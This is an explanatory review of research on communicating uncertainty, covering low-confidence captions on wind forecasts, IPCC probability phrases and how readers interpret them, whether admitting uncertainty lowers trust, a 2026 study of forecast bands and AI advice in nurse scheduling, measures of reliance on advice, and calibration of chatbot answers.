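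When each extra forecast cost one cent, people viewed far fewer, and some decided after seeing only the first. This was a poor way to save money, because wrongly leaving the power on cost 25 cents in this version. In one group, the first forecast was always the lowest of the 20 and the second the highest, so they could see the full range by paying one cent. Those who rarely paid for another forecast left the power on 69% of the time when the wind became dangerous, compared with 34% for the rest of the group. Overall, they lost an average of 15 cents, while the others gained 81.

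Matzen and colleagues doubt that a small cost would stop a real operator from getting more information. Operators can also plan ahead, for example by installing weather stations before the fire season. The wind experiments with captions are therefore better evidence of which designs change decisions than of how often an electricity company would cut the power. No grid operators took part, so it is still unknown whether low forecaster confidence would make professionals hesitate or make them more cautious.

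### Putting the doubt into the band

If forecasters know roughly how much to widen the range to reflect their doubts, they can draw a wider band instead of adding a caption. Suppose they think the true spread is twice what the model calculates. At a calculated risk of 25%, the wider band would rise above the 50 mph line, and people who follow the simple rule would switch off. That would be the best choice, because the risk is really about 37%. At 75%, the band would still cross the line, so they would switch off too. In principle, the wider band would produce the useful part of the response to low confidence without the harmful part.

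Padilla and colleagues describe statistical methods that combine expert judgements with calculated uncertainty in this way, mostly to pool the results of clinical trials. They caution that the combined figure may reduce trust, because readers can no longer see which part came from the data and which from the experts. Neither their experiments nor the later wind experiments tested how people respond to an adjusted band.

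A caption is more honest than a number when forecasters can't quantify their doubts. For example, they may know that a model has never worked well in a particular valley without knowing how large its errors will be. But "low confidence" alone leaves readers to guess whether the wind is likely to be stronger or weaker than forecast. If forecasters know which is more likely, adding it to the caption would give readers a reason to change their plans rather than just hesitate.

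## Probability words in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has to state how sure it is of hundreds of findings. Many of these rest on models, measurements and expert judgement, so the IPCC often uses phrases such as "very likely" instead of exact probabilities. It defines each phrase as a range of probabilities, but in experiments most readers' estimates fall outside these ranges.

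### A scale for likelihood and a scale for confidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven phrases.

| Phrase | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
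| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" extends to 100%, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both likely and very likely.

The separate confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Much like the captions on the wind forecasts, the level describes the basis for a finding. Under the guidance, authors should not treat it as a probability, so "high confidence" doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

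Few readers can know the convention that connects the two scales. Authors who give a probability may leave out the confidence level if it is high or very high, so "very likely" on its own implies at least high confidence. "About as likely as not" means that authors have estimated a probability near the middle of the probability scale. They are not supposed to use it when they don't know the probability.

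The 2010 version is still current, although work on the Seventh Assessment Report has begun. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops in February, cites it for the confidence statements. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes criticism that authors applied the system inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between the system's scales remain unclear.

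### The numbers readers supply

Most people probably use a word like "likely" fairly consistently over time, but its meaning varies from person to person. It may mean at least a 50% chance to one person and at least 75% to another, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. Some participants had no guidance, and some could click a button to see the IPCC's table defining the probability phrases. The rest saw a range of probabilities beside each phrase, either the official range or a narrower one within it.

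| Phrase | Official range | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The typical participant did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely" when the text gave no probability range. Printing the range reduced the share of estimates outside the official limits from 53% to 41%. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean a probability of less than 70%.

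The wording of the test sentences may explain part of the trouble with the negative phrases. To balance the test, the researchers changed "likely" to "unlikely" in four sentences, which produced statements such as "It is very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Readers who missed one of the negatives might have answered 90% instead of 10%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes the results of the multi-country study, which had almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries, in 17 languages. All participants read eight sentences. One group had access to the official table, and the other saw the range beside every phrase.

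| Phrase | Estimates within the official range, table only | Estimates within the official range, range beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Printing the range raised the average from about 27% to 40%. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than intended. Printing the range also made the phrases' meanings more similar across languages. This could be useful in China, since *Lost in translation* reports that Chinese readers departed much further from the official meanings than British readers did.

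These percentages are hard to compare between phrases because random answers would fall within the official range about a third of the time for "likely" but only a tenth of the time for "very likely". The 38% for "likely" is barely better than guessing, while the 19% for "very likely" is almost twice as good as guessing. The scoring also counts 60% and 5% as equally wrong answers for "likely". The medians from the Illinois experiment give a fairer idea of the typical error, which was small for "likely" and large for "very unlikely".

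It is still odd that 63% of estimates for "very likely" fell outside the official range even when the sentence included it. Some readers may have doubted the claim and given their own opinion instead of the authors'. The notation may also have contributed. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) cite evidence in *Verbal probabilities* that people give less moderate answers when they see both ends of a range, such as "0–33%", than when they see only "<33%".

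### Why a table at the back is not enough

Wintle and colleagues tested where to put the numerical ranges that define probability words. They asked 924 people, just over half of them Australian, to interpret statements from US intelligence reports. The intelligence agencies use a scale similar to the one in climate reports, but its ranges don't overlap.

| How participants could see the ranges | Best estimates within the official range |
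|---|---|
| Not at all | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 64% |
| Pop-up when the mouse is over the phrase | 65% |
| In brackets beside the phrase | 82% |

Fewer than half of those with the link opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two statements out of eight, interpreting the rest without it. Wintle and colleagues found that even people who used the link or the pop-up gave answers that matched the official ranges less closely than those of people who saw the brackets.

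The brackets improved scores more here than in the climate studies, and every group scored much higher. The intelligence scale is easier to follow, and its ranges are closer to ordinary usage. The participants had also signed up in advance to hear about a research project, so they may have been unusually careful.

Budescu proposes changing the IPCC's ranges to fit what people already think the words mean. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from Americans' everyday use of the phrases and applied them to answers from Australia and the UK. About 40% of answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Part of this gain arises simply because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider, so more answers count as right. The wider ranges would also make IPCC reports less precise about an outcome that really has a 95% probability. Wintle and colleagues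 suggest reserving some words for the most extreme probabilities, since people on average read the phrases at the ends of the scale as closer to 50% than intended.

Institutions define "likely" differently. It means 66–100% in IPCC reports and 55–80% in US intelligence reports. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives ranges of 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. A US intelligence report would therefore call an outcome with a 60% probability "likely", while an IPCC report would call it "about as likely as not". Including the number in the sentence lets people who read both kinds of report ignore the difference in definitions.

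Authors can also use numbers to show when a finding is more precise than its label. In the Illinois experiment, people who saw narrower ranges than the official ones also gave narrower ranges. For "very likely", their ranges were 11 percentage points wide, compared with 23 for people who saw the official range. Budescu recommends that authors always print a range and narrow it when the evidence allows.

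IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the multi-country study. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for SciDev.Net, quote one who thought the panel should consider it carefully. Another saw no reason to change the wording, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood it and raised no serious objection. But people who misread a phrase have no reason to object to it, since they assume everyone else reads it the same way.

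### Severe and mild outcomes

The official ranges are meant to apply whatever the outcome, but readers adjust them for severity. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* (Milne, Glendining and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe than when it was more neutral.

One possible reason is that underestimating a risk can do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose an engineer says that a dam is unlikely to fail. Residents who take this to mean 5% when the engineer meant 25% may stay in their homes and drown. If they make the opposite mistake, they may leave unnecessarily. They have good reason to choose a number near the top of what "unlikely" could mean, whereas someone told that a light shower is unlikely does not.

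How common an event is can also affect the number readers attach to a probability word, and this can counteract the effect of severity. Readers of a medicine leaflet may take "rarely" to mean a higher probability in "rarely causes headaches" than in "rarely causes blindness", because headaches are more common. Many disasters are both severe and rare, so it is hard to predict whether severity or rarity will have the stronger influence.

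Experts adjust their words too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50% or less, and one thought it could mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high for a skier, which may be why some forecasters would call it likely.

If readers expect experts to use strong words for dangerous events, they may discount those words and underestimate the risks in a report that uses the words strictly. Patt and Schrag suggested in 2003 that such a mismatch could lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. The 2010 guidance warns authors that readers may adjust for an event's severity, and recommends giving a numerical range or a full distribution instead where there is enough information.

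### "Unlikely" or "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey similar probabilities but leave readers with different impressions. "Unlikely" draws attention to reasons something might not happen, while "a small probability" draws attention to reasons it might. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues tested the effects of this difference in eight experiments with 4,150 people.

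In the second experiment, 481 UK residents saw either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". Their average probability estimates were similar, at 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". But 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise unlikely was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Participants also used a graph of model results to name a sea-level rise that fitted the phrase. With "unlikely", 60% chose a value that no model had produced, compared with 11% with "a small possibility".

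Another experiment attributed a statement about 3 °C of global warming to the IPCC and asked how many of 100 scientists would agree. The average answer was 42 when the statement called this warming "unlikely", 59 when it gave "a small probability" and 62 when it gave "a 10–33% probability". Participants were about equally concerned in every group.

The wording may matter less than whether the statement contradicts what people expect. Rephrasing the 3 °C forecast as "likely" not to happen produced an average of only 40. People who think that scientists expect severe warming may have read both this version and the "unlikely" version as dissent. In a later experiment, "unlikely" lowered perceived agreement about temperature when the forecast assumed low emissions, but had no significant effect when the forecast assumed high emissions and predicted more warming than people expected.

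Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a small probability" for rare but serious events. They cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". "Unlikely" still suits claims that readers should set aside, such as the claim that current climate change is natural. In 2021 the IPCC introduced "low likelihood", which is closer to the recommended wording but, like "unlikely", directs attention to why the event might not happen.

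### Thirty per cent of what?

A number states how large a probability is, but readers may not know what the percentage refers to. A 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that it rains on about three in ten days with such a forecast. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities whether the forecast meant this, rain for 30% of the time, or rain over 30% of the area. Most people chose the correct explanation in New York, but in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan the most common answer was 30% of the time.

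A forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" leaves out the words "of days like tomorrow", so readers assume it means 30% of something familiar and easy to divide, such as the region or the day. This mistake can change a decision. Someone planning a four-hour garden party who expects rain for 30% of the time will expect 72 minutes of it and hire a tent, although there is a 70% chance that they won't need one. Forecasters can prevent the mistake by saying that it rains on three out of ten days like tomorrow.

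That remedy is harder to apply to climate, because there is only one 21st century. IPCC authors can also base a probability on expert judgement, so a 70% probability of a certain sea-level rise does not necessarily mean that 70% of models or 70% of scientists predict it, though readers might take it that way. The participants who read "a 10–33% probability" estimated that 62 in 100 scientists agreed, so they at least did not generally take the probability for a share of scientists.

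### Tests on professional users

Milne and colleagues tested the IPCC's phrases on 64 people who use estimates of UK greenhouse gas emissions in their work. The participants looked at six posters that presented the uncertainty in farm emissions in different ways: the phrases, probabilities, 95% intervals, histograms, box plots and bars shaded darker for more probable values.

For each of the four questions the posters addressed, between 40 and 51 participants said the phrases gave too little information, compared with 7 to 12 for box plots. One question asked for the size of emissions, where the IPCC's phrases don't apply, and the only description of the figures on the poster was "very uncertain". In the final vote, 47% preferred box plots, 17% shaded bars and 10% words.

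Box plots won mainly because 64% of participants worked in research, where such plots are common. When the researchers asked whether it was clear from each poster that England's emissions were the most uncertain, the shaded bars did best. Neither result measures comprehension directly. Participants judged for themselves whether a message was clear, and some had made the common mistake of reading the height of a distribution as an amount, taking a taller histogram to mean larger emissions.

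The phrases also had traffic-light colours, with green for "likely" and above, amber for the middle and red for "unlikely" and below. Red was supposed to mark the most uncertain outcomes, but the amber phrase was the most uncertain, because an exceptionally unlikely outcome is almost certain not to happen. Of those who answered, 56% said the colours didn't help. Milne and colleagues recommend annotated box plots for researchers, and a combination of words, shaded bars and numbers for everyone else.

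The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on food risks, also adapts its advice to the audience. Its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three levels of reader and eight ways to express an assessment's uncertainty, from an unqualified conclusion to a full probability distribution.

Hart and colleagues acknowledge that they had little evidence. An earlier review by the authority had found no clear answer on which methods work best. The research they selected covered six of the eight forms, but not unqualified conclusions or assessments that reach no conclusion. The authority's own focus groups in 2016 and online survey in 2017 covered four forms, and both had weaknesses in design and execution. Where evidence was missing, Hart and colleagues relied on judgement. Their advice is therefore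 better evidence of what experienced communicators consider sensible than of what readers understand.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Readers may expect official statistics and scientific findings to be exact. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

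Words may have done worse than numerical ranges because they didn't state how large the uncertainty was. Readers who are told only that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower may imagine a much larger error than a printed range would show. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that people distrust words in themselves.

In a study of sea-level predictions, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) found that Americans trusted scientists more when a prediction included both a best and a worst case. The gain disappeared when readers were also told that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. Readers apparently accepted uncertainty more easily when it had limits. This is awkward for the IPCC, which uses its confidence scale partly to convey doubts that it can't express as a probability.

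Juanchich and colleagues cite several studies in which experts who admitted uncertainty seemed less competent, and others in which people trusted them more. In one study that found more trust, openness about the negative features of COVID-19 vaccines also made people less willing to accept the vaccines. That study concerned drawbacks as well as uncertainty, so uncertainty alone may not explain either effect.

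## Staffing forecasts and AI advice in a hospital

In most hospitals, ward managers plan nurses' shifts four to ten weeks ahead, before they know how much care patients will need or which colleagues will be off sick. A forecast can improve the plan only if managers act on it, even if they say they trust it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, a 2026 study by Alice Rollwagen, Emily Schiller and colleagues, examined how hospital staff read such forecasts and whether they accepted an AI system's advice on the schedule.

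All 16 participants worked at the same hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant ward managers, who rated their scheduling experience at 4.8 out of 5 on average. The other four were nurses with less planning experience. Most of the group knew the job well, so any misreading of a chart was probably not due to unfamiliarity with staffing.

### Demand and absences on the late shift

The prototype forecast care demand and unplanned absences for each of the next 30 days. German hospitals score patients' needs in minutes of care. The software added up the ward's minutes for a shift and divided the total by 480, the number of minutes in one nurse's shift, so a shift with 3,840 minutes of care needed eight nurses.

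Every participant used three versions of the forecast charts. The first showed only a line for the best forecast. The second added a lighter band for the 95% prediction interval and a button that opened an explanatory note. The third also had a button that opened a comparison of the previous month's forecasts with what happened. The researchers varied the order of the first two versions but always showed the one with past performance last.

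The note explained that the dark line was the most likely forecast and the lighter area showed other values considered possible. It ended with the sentence "The wider the area, the more uncertain the forecast."

Participants answered questions about the late shifts from 10 to 20 March. Since more than one day could be right, the researchers scored answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lower when an answer misses right days or includes wrong ones. If two days are right and someone names both plus two wrong ones, precision is 0.5, because half of the named days are right, and recall is 1, because every right day is named. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67.

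| Question | Line only | Band and note | Band, note and past performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| On which days is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| On which days are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| On which days is the demand forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| On which days is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

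Scores on the first question were high partly because the interface highlighted the days that needed action. On the two questions about uncertainty, people tended to look for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. One participant chose a day "because the forecast uncertainty indicates a peak there". Others mistook the band for the forecast itself, a form of the deterministic construal error.

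Suppose the forecast for Tuesday is 12 nurses, with a band from 11 to 13, and for Friday 8 nurses, with a band from 5 to 11. Friday's band is three times as wide, but Tuesday's is higher on the chart. A planner who thinks Tuesday is more uncertain will keep a nurse in reserve that day instead of Friday.

Participants differed sharply, which the averages don't show. In the last version, the scores for the least uncertain demand forecast are consistent with four people answering perfectly, one getting half the answer right and 11 getting none of it. Most people found the band meaningless or were misled by it.

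Some of the errors may have had other causes. About a quarter of participants also failed to find the days with the most absences, a task that required reading only the line. Participants had to select the right tab and shift first, so a few may have been looking at the wrong chart.

The questions may also have encouraged the error. In the published list, the question about the lowest demand comes just before the one about the lowest uncertainty in the demand forecast. The answer to the first is the lowest point on the chart, and participants may have looked there again for the second. Similarly, the question about the highest absences comes just before the one about the highest uncertainty. A question such as "Which day's forecast could be most wrong?" would test the same understanding without drawing attention to height.

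### A note behind a button

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that brief explanations are not enough to correct the misreading. Their evidence supports this, since most people answered wrongly with the note available, including some who had read it. But it doesn't show that the note had no effect, because every version with a band also had the note. Scores might have been even lower without it.

The paper also doesn't report how many participants opened the note. When Wintle and colleagues put a table of definitions behind a link, fewer than half of their participants opened it. Instructions corrected some beliefs about the hurricane cone, so a note that everyone reads might work better than one behind a button.

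Better wording might also help. The note leaves out the 95% figure and describes the band as the values considered possible, which implies that demand cannot fall outside it. If the bands were accurate and the errors on different days were independent, demand would have a 43% chance of falling outside the band on at least one of the 11 days. The researchers recommend adding a worked example, such as a comparison of a day with a narrow band and a day with a wide one. To test this, they would need to show separate groups the same band with no note, with the original note or with the example.

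The forecasts came from a real model, but the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. In a real forecast, the widths might differ less from day to day, which would make the questions harder. The bands might also widen steadily with time, and then people could find the most uncertain day without understanding the band. Hand-drawn bands also can't be calibrated, so a planner would have gained nothing by using them well.

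### Lower confidence

After each version, participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was 5.00 with only the line, 3.94 with the band and note, and 4.44 when participants could also see past performance. Only the fall from 5.00 to 3.94 was statistically significant.

The partial recovery might be due to practice rather than past performance. The version with past performance always came last, and one participant reported feeling a little more confident "by the third time". Practice might also explain why people found more of the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts in this version, since they had just answered the same question.

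The paper doesn't discuss one possible cause of the fall in confidence. With the band, participants had to answer two extra questions, both difficult, before they rated their confidence. Struggling with those questions may have made them feel less sure of everything. The researchers could have checked this by asking some participants only the three questions that applied to every version.

Lower confidence can be appropriate. A planner who treats a forecast of eight nurses as certain is overconfident, and a wide band should correct that. In this study, though, confusion more likely explains the lower confidence, because most people could not tell which days were uncertain. The band had little effect on how well they read the rest of the chart. Their average score on the three shared questions was 0.81 with only the line and 0.79 with the band. Trust in the system, measured by questionnaire,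 also did not change significantly.

### From a wide band to an extra nurse

Even participants who broadly understood the band were unsure how to use it. Of 44 comments about the band or the note, the researchers classified 23 as negative and five as positive. One person asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another said that knowing the program was uncertain was not much use to a planner, but that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan extra staff.

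Planning extra staff is the right response. Suppose the best forecast is eight nurses on both Monday and Thursday, but the 95% band runs from 7 to 9 on Monday and from 5 to 11 on Thursday. Suppose also that being one nurse short does three times as much harm as having one too many. The planner should keep adding staff as long as the chance of needing more is above 25%. If demand is normally distributed, that chance falls to 25% at about 8.3 nurses on Monday and 9.0 on Thursday. Rounded to whole nurses, that means eight on Monday and nine on Thursday, whereas a planner using only the forecast line would schedule eight on both days.

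The prototype gave no rule like this. The study also can't show whether the band would have improved schedules, because participants could find the days that needed action from the highlighting alone.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing the band with coloured risk categories, or with a written warning when uncertainty passes a threshold. They also suggest showing the details only on request and telling planners what to do on uncertain days. They tested none of these ideas, and evidence from other fields suggests the first two could cause new problems. Students who saw coloured tornado forecasts tended to confuse likelihood with severity, so planners might take a Thursday marked red to mean high demand. "Low confidence" captions on wind forecasts made people hesitate, even when the risk clearly justified action.

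A direct recommendation, such as "plan one extra nurse", avoids both problems. But someone has to decide how much worse a shortage is than a surplus, and the answer probably differs between intensive care and an ordinary ward.

### Reasons attached to scheduling advice

In the second part of the study, the same 16 people reviewed advice on changing an existing schedule. A rule-based program looked for single changes that would bring staffing closer to the forecasts or fix a breach of the working-time rules. For example, it might suggest a day off for a nurse on an overstaffed shift. Participants saw six suggestions with a short reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without reasons. They could accept or decline each suggestion.

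On average, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 of the six without (72 and 71 out of 96 in total). Their confidence was also almost the same, at 5.75 and 5.69 out of 7. With only 16 participants, who varied widely in how many suggestions they accepted, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a suggestion per person.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked. When the advice came with reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%, and the share spent on the schedule fell from 71% to 64%. The researchers suspect that participants took the reasons as reassurance and checked the schedule less. They compare this to "placebic" explanations, which increase trust just by being present, regardless of their content.

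A less worrying explanation is that more text takes longer to read, so the share of time left for everything else tends to fall. The average times in seconds fit the researchers' suspicion somewhat better, because people spent about 14 seconds longer on the advice and 20 seconds less on the schedule, while the total time stayed about the same. However, times varied so much between people that these changes could be due to chance.

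Less checking does harm only when the advice is wrong. The paper doesn't describe any deliberately bad suggestions, so we can't tell whether accepting about three quarters of the suggestions was too many or too few. Useful reasons should make people accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones. But *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people were more likely to follow a model's prediction when it came with an explanation, whether or not the prediction was right.

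A reason such as "reduction of overstaffing" also gives an experienced planner little to evaluate, because the schedule already shows how many nurses are on each shift. Planners' main advantage over the program is their knowledge of factors it doesn't include, such as colleagues' wishes. Several participants thought a person should have the final say for this reason. Those who were more confident in their decisions accepted fewer suggestions, perhaps because they relied more on this knowledge.

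Eleven participants found the reasons useful, and five said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice, but acceptance hardly changed. Three never noticed the reasons. A questionnaire alone would have overstated the effect of the reasons.

### How far people move towards a model

People can only accept or decline a suggestion to change one shift, but they can adopt part of a numerical forecast. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the model's answer that the person moves:

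weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a planner expects to need 10 nurses, sees a forecast of 14 and settles on 11. The planner has moved a quarter of the way towards the forecast, so the weight is 0.25. Staying at 10 would give a weight of 0, and adopting 14 would give 1. Moving away from the forecast, to 9, would give −0.25.

The measure is erratic when the first estimate is close to the model's. A planner who starts at 13, sees a forecast of 14 and ends at 15 has a weight of 2, despite moving by only two nurses. If the first estimate is also 14, the weight is undefined. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) therefore excluded first estimates within one point of the model's. It also counted weights above 1 as 1 and weights below −1 as −1.

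Researchers can instead look for the single weight that best fits everyone's revisions, which can differ considerably from the average of the individual weights. Suppose the model forecasts 14, one planner moves from 10 to 11 and another moves from 13 to 14. Their individual weights on the model's forecast are 0.25 and 1, which average about 0.63. The single weight with the smallest squared errors is 0.29, because the planner who started further from the model's forecast has much more influence on it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) used this method and found that people who saw recommendations from two AI systems still put about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

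### Whether showing uncertainty increases reliance

The nurse study measured confidence in the forecasts but not how far participants adopted them. Other experiments have measured this, with conflicting results.

Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Most participants predicted the results of sports matches and then saw a statistical model's best guess. Some also read an interval in words, such as a 75% chance that two teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In the ten sports studies, people chose the model's guess over their own about 3 percentage points more often when they saw the interval. In the study that measured weight of advice, it was 0.03 to 0.04 higher with the interval.

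The researchers suggest that an adviser who gives only an exact score may seem less credible to people who know that sport is unpredictable. An interval also lets people check their own guess. Someone who predicted 75 points can see that this is far outside the likely range and may switch to the model's prediction of 45.

An effect of 3 points is small, but it shows that admitting uncertainty does not necessarily make people less willing to follow advice. However, the effect did not depend on the quality of the advice, some of which was deliberately poor. The interval apparently made the model more persuasive without helping people recognize when to ignore it.

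Pictures of uncertainty have had less consistent effects. In *Should I Follow this Model?*, Leffrang and Müller (2021) asked 79 students to predict how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy over the next three weeks. The students could then revise their predictions after seeing a model's forecast, which appeared as a single line, a line with a 95% band or 20 possible lines (an ensemble display).

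The band had no clear effect. With the band, the typical gap between the students' final forecasts and the model's could have been anywhere from 22% smaller to 26% larger than with the single line. With the 20 lines, the gap was about 45% larger. Leffrang and Müller expected the opposite, because ensemble displays often help people understand uncertainty. They suggest that seeing many possible futures made students more aware of the model's uncertainty, so they gave its advice less weight. They also acknowledge that the lines may simply have confused people.

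The students would usually have been more accurate if they had stayed closer to the model, since its median error was 11 beds compared with 18 for their first forecasts. But the model also made some very large errors, so its average error was slightly higher than theirs (33 compared with 31). The students' exam credit did not depend directly on their accuracy, so they had little reason to work out when the model was likely to be right.

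Leffrang and Müller (2025) compared the three displays again in a later experiment with 239 people, reported in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*. They found a U-shaped relation between the display of uncertainty and forecasting performance, and emphasize the benefits of the 95% band. Showing uncertainty without letting it dominate the chart may therefore be better than either extreme.

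Rollwagen and colleagues contrast the nurses' loss of confidence with earlier work in which intervals increased people's confidence and use of advice. They cite both of Leffrang and Müller's papers as examples, but the 2021 experiment found no such benefit from the band. The nurses' reaction is therefore less unusual than Rollwagen and colleagues suggest.

In McGrath and colleagues' experiment, 190 people estimated the monthly rent of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and revised their estimates after seeing a model's prediction. Some also saw a density plot of the possible rents, and their final estimates were on average $49 closer to the model's than those of people who saw only the prediction.

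But the density plots didn't make people change their estimates significantly more. Part of the $49 may reflect how far from the model's estimate each group started. If one group starts $300 away and another $350, and both move $200 towards it, they end $100 and $150 away, although neither responded more strongly. The starting distances didn't differ significantly either, so it is hard to say how much of the $49 is due to the plots.

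Showing uncertainty can also make people rely less on a model. In a study by Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), which Rollwagen and colleagues summarize, 17 lay people worked on a house-price task with various kinds of computer support. When a model's predictions were shown with their uncertainty, participants reasoned more analytically and were less likely to over-rely on the model. The study was qualitative and very small, so it is better evidence of how people might use uncertainty than of how often they do.

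### When to trust the model more

These results are easier to compare by asking how much weight a model deserves. Suppose the planner's and the model's errors are independent and average zero, with standard deviations *s* and *m*. The combination with the smallest squared error on average gives the model a weight of

*s*² / (*s*² + *m*²).

The earlier forecasts for Tuesday and Friday have 95% bands of 11 to 13 nurses and 5 to 11 nurses, so their standard deviations are about 0.5 and 1.5. If the planner's own errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the best weight to give the forecast is about 0.9 on Tuesday and 0.5 on Friday. A planner who uses the same weight on both days is ignoring the width of the bands, even if the average weight is about right.

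A good uncertainty display should make people rely on the model more on days when its forecast is more certain. A change in average acceptance can't show whether this happens. Gaertig and Simmons found that people followed advice about equally often with a 75% and a 95% interval, which is appropriate because both intervals described the same forecasts. A better test would compare forecasts that differ in uncertainty.

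The rent experiment came closer to such a test. Its density plots had a standard deviation of either $80 or $250, and one of the wider plots had two peaks, with very little probability at the predicted rent between them. Even people who saw this plot gave final estimates closer to the prediction than people who were shown no information about uncertainty. Among people with little or no background in machine learning, estimates changed by a similar amount for all the plots. People with a strong background changed their estimates most when the distribution was narrow, as they should, but only 8 to 15 of them saw each version.

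Other studies suggest that showing uncertainty can help people use AI advice better. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that people doing a skin cancer screening task relied on an AI system more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2024) found in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* that people made better decisions when they saw good estimates of uncertainty for individual predictions than when they saw the predictions alone.

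*Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge* (Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) suggests that some people treat an AI system as an expert and others as a second opinion, depending on their knowledge of the subject. In the rent experiment, people who had lived in or around Cambridge started closer to the model and changed their estimates less. Experienced ward managers might similarly have good reason to change their estimates less than new managers do, so whether a given weight on the AI's advice is sensible or careless could depend on the manager's experience.

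Workload may matter too. Zhou and colleagues (2017) found that showing intervals around a model's performance increased trust when a task took little mental effort and reduced it when the task was demanding. The nurses and planners in the 2026 study worked in a quiet room set up to avoid distractions, and several still complained of too much information. They would have even less attention for the width of a band on a busy ward.

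## Hedged and confident wording in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually answer in prose, without an interval, a colour or a percentage, so readers have to judge from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. The large language model behind a chatbot computes probabilities for the words it might write next. Researchers can use these to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, but readers rarely see that estimate.

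### Two gaps in one set of answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, and the model's internal probability of being right is 90% for each of the first 50 answers and 30% for each of the other 50. The model is perfectly calibrated if 45 of the first 50 and 15 of the other 50 are right. If only 30 of the first 50 were right, its accuracy on those questions would be 60%, which is 30 percentage points below its internal probability.

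Readers can also misjudge a model's accuracy, even when the model's own probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If a reader gives each of 100 answers an 80% chance of being right but only 60 are right, the reader overestimates the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

If the reader learned to give every answer 60%, the gap would close, but the reader still couldn't tell which 40 answers were wrong. Researchers call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination. They often measure it with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In the example, the model's AUC is about 0.81 and the reader's is 0.5.

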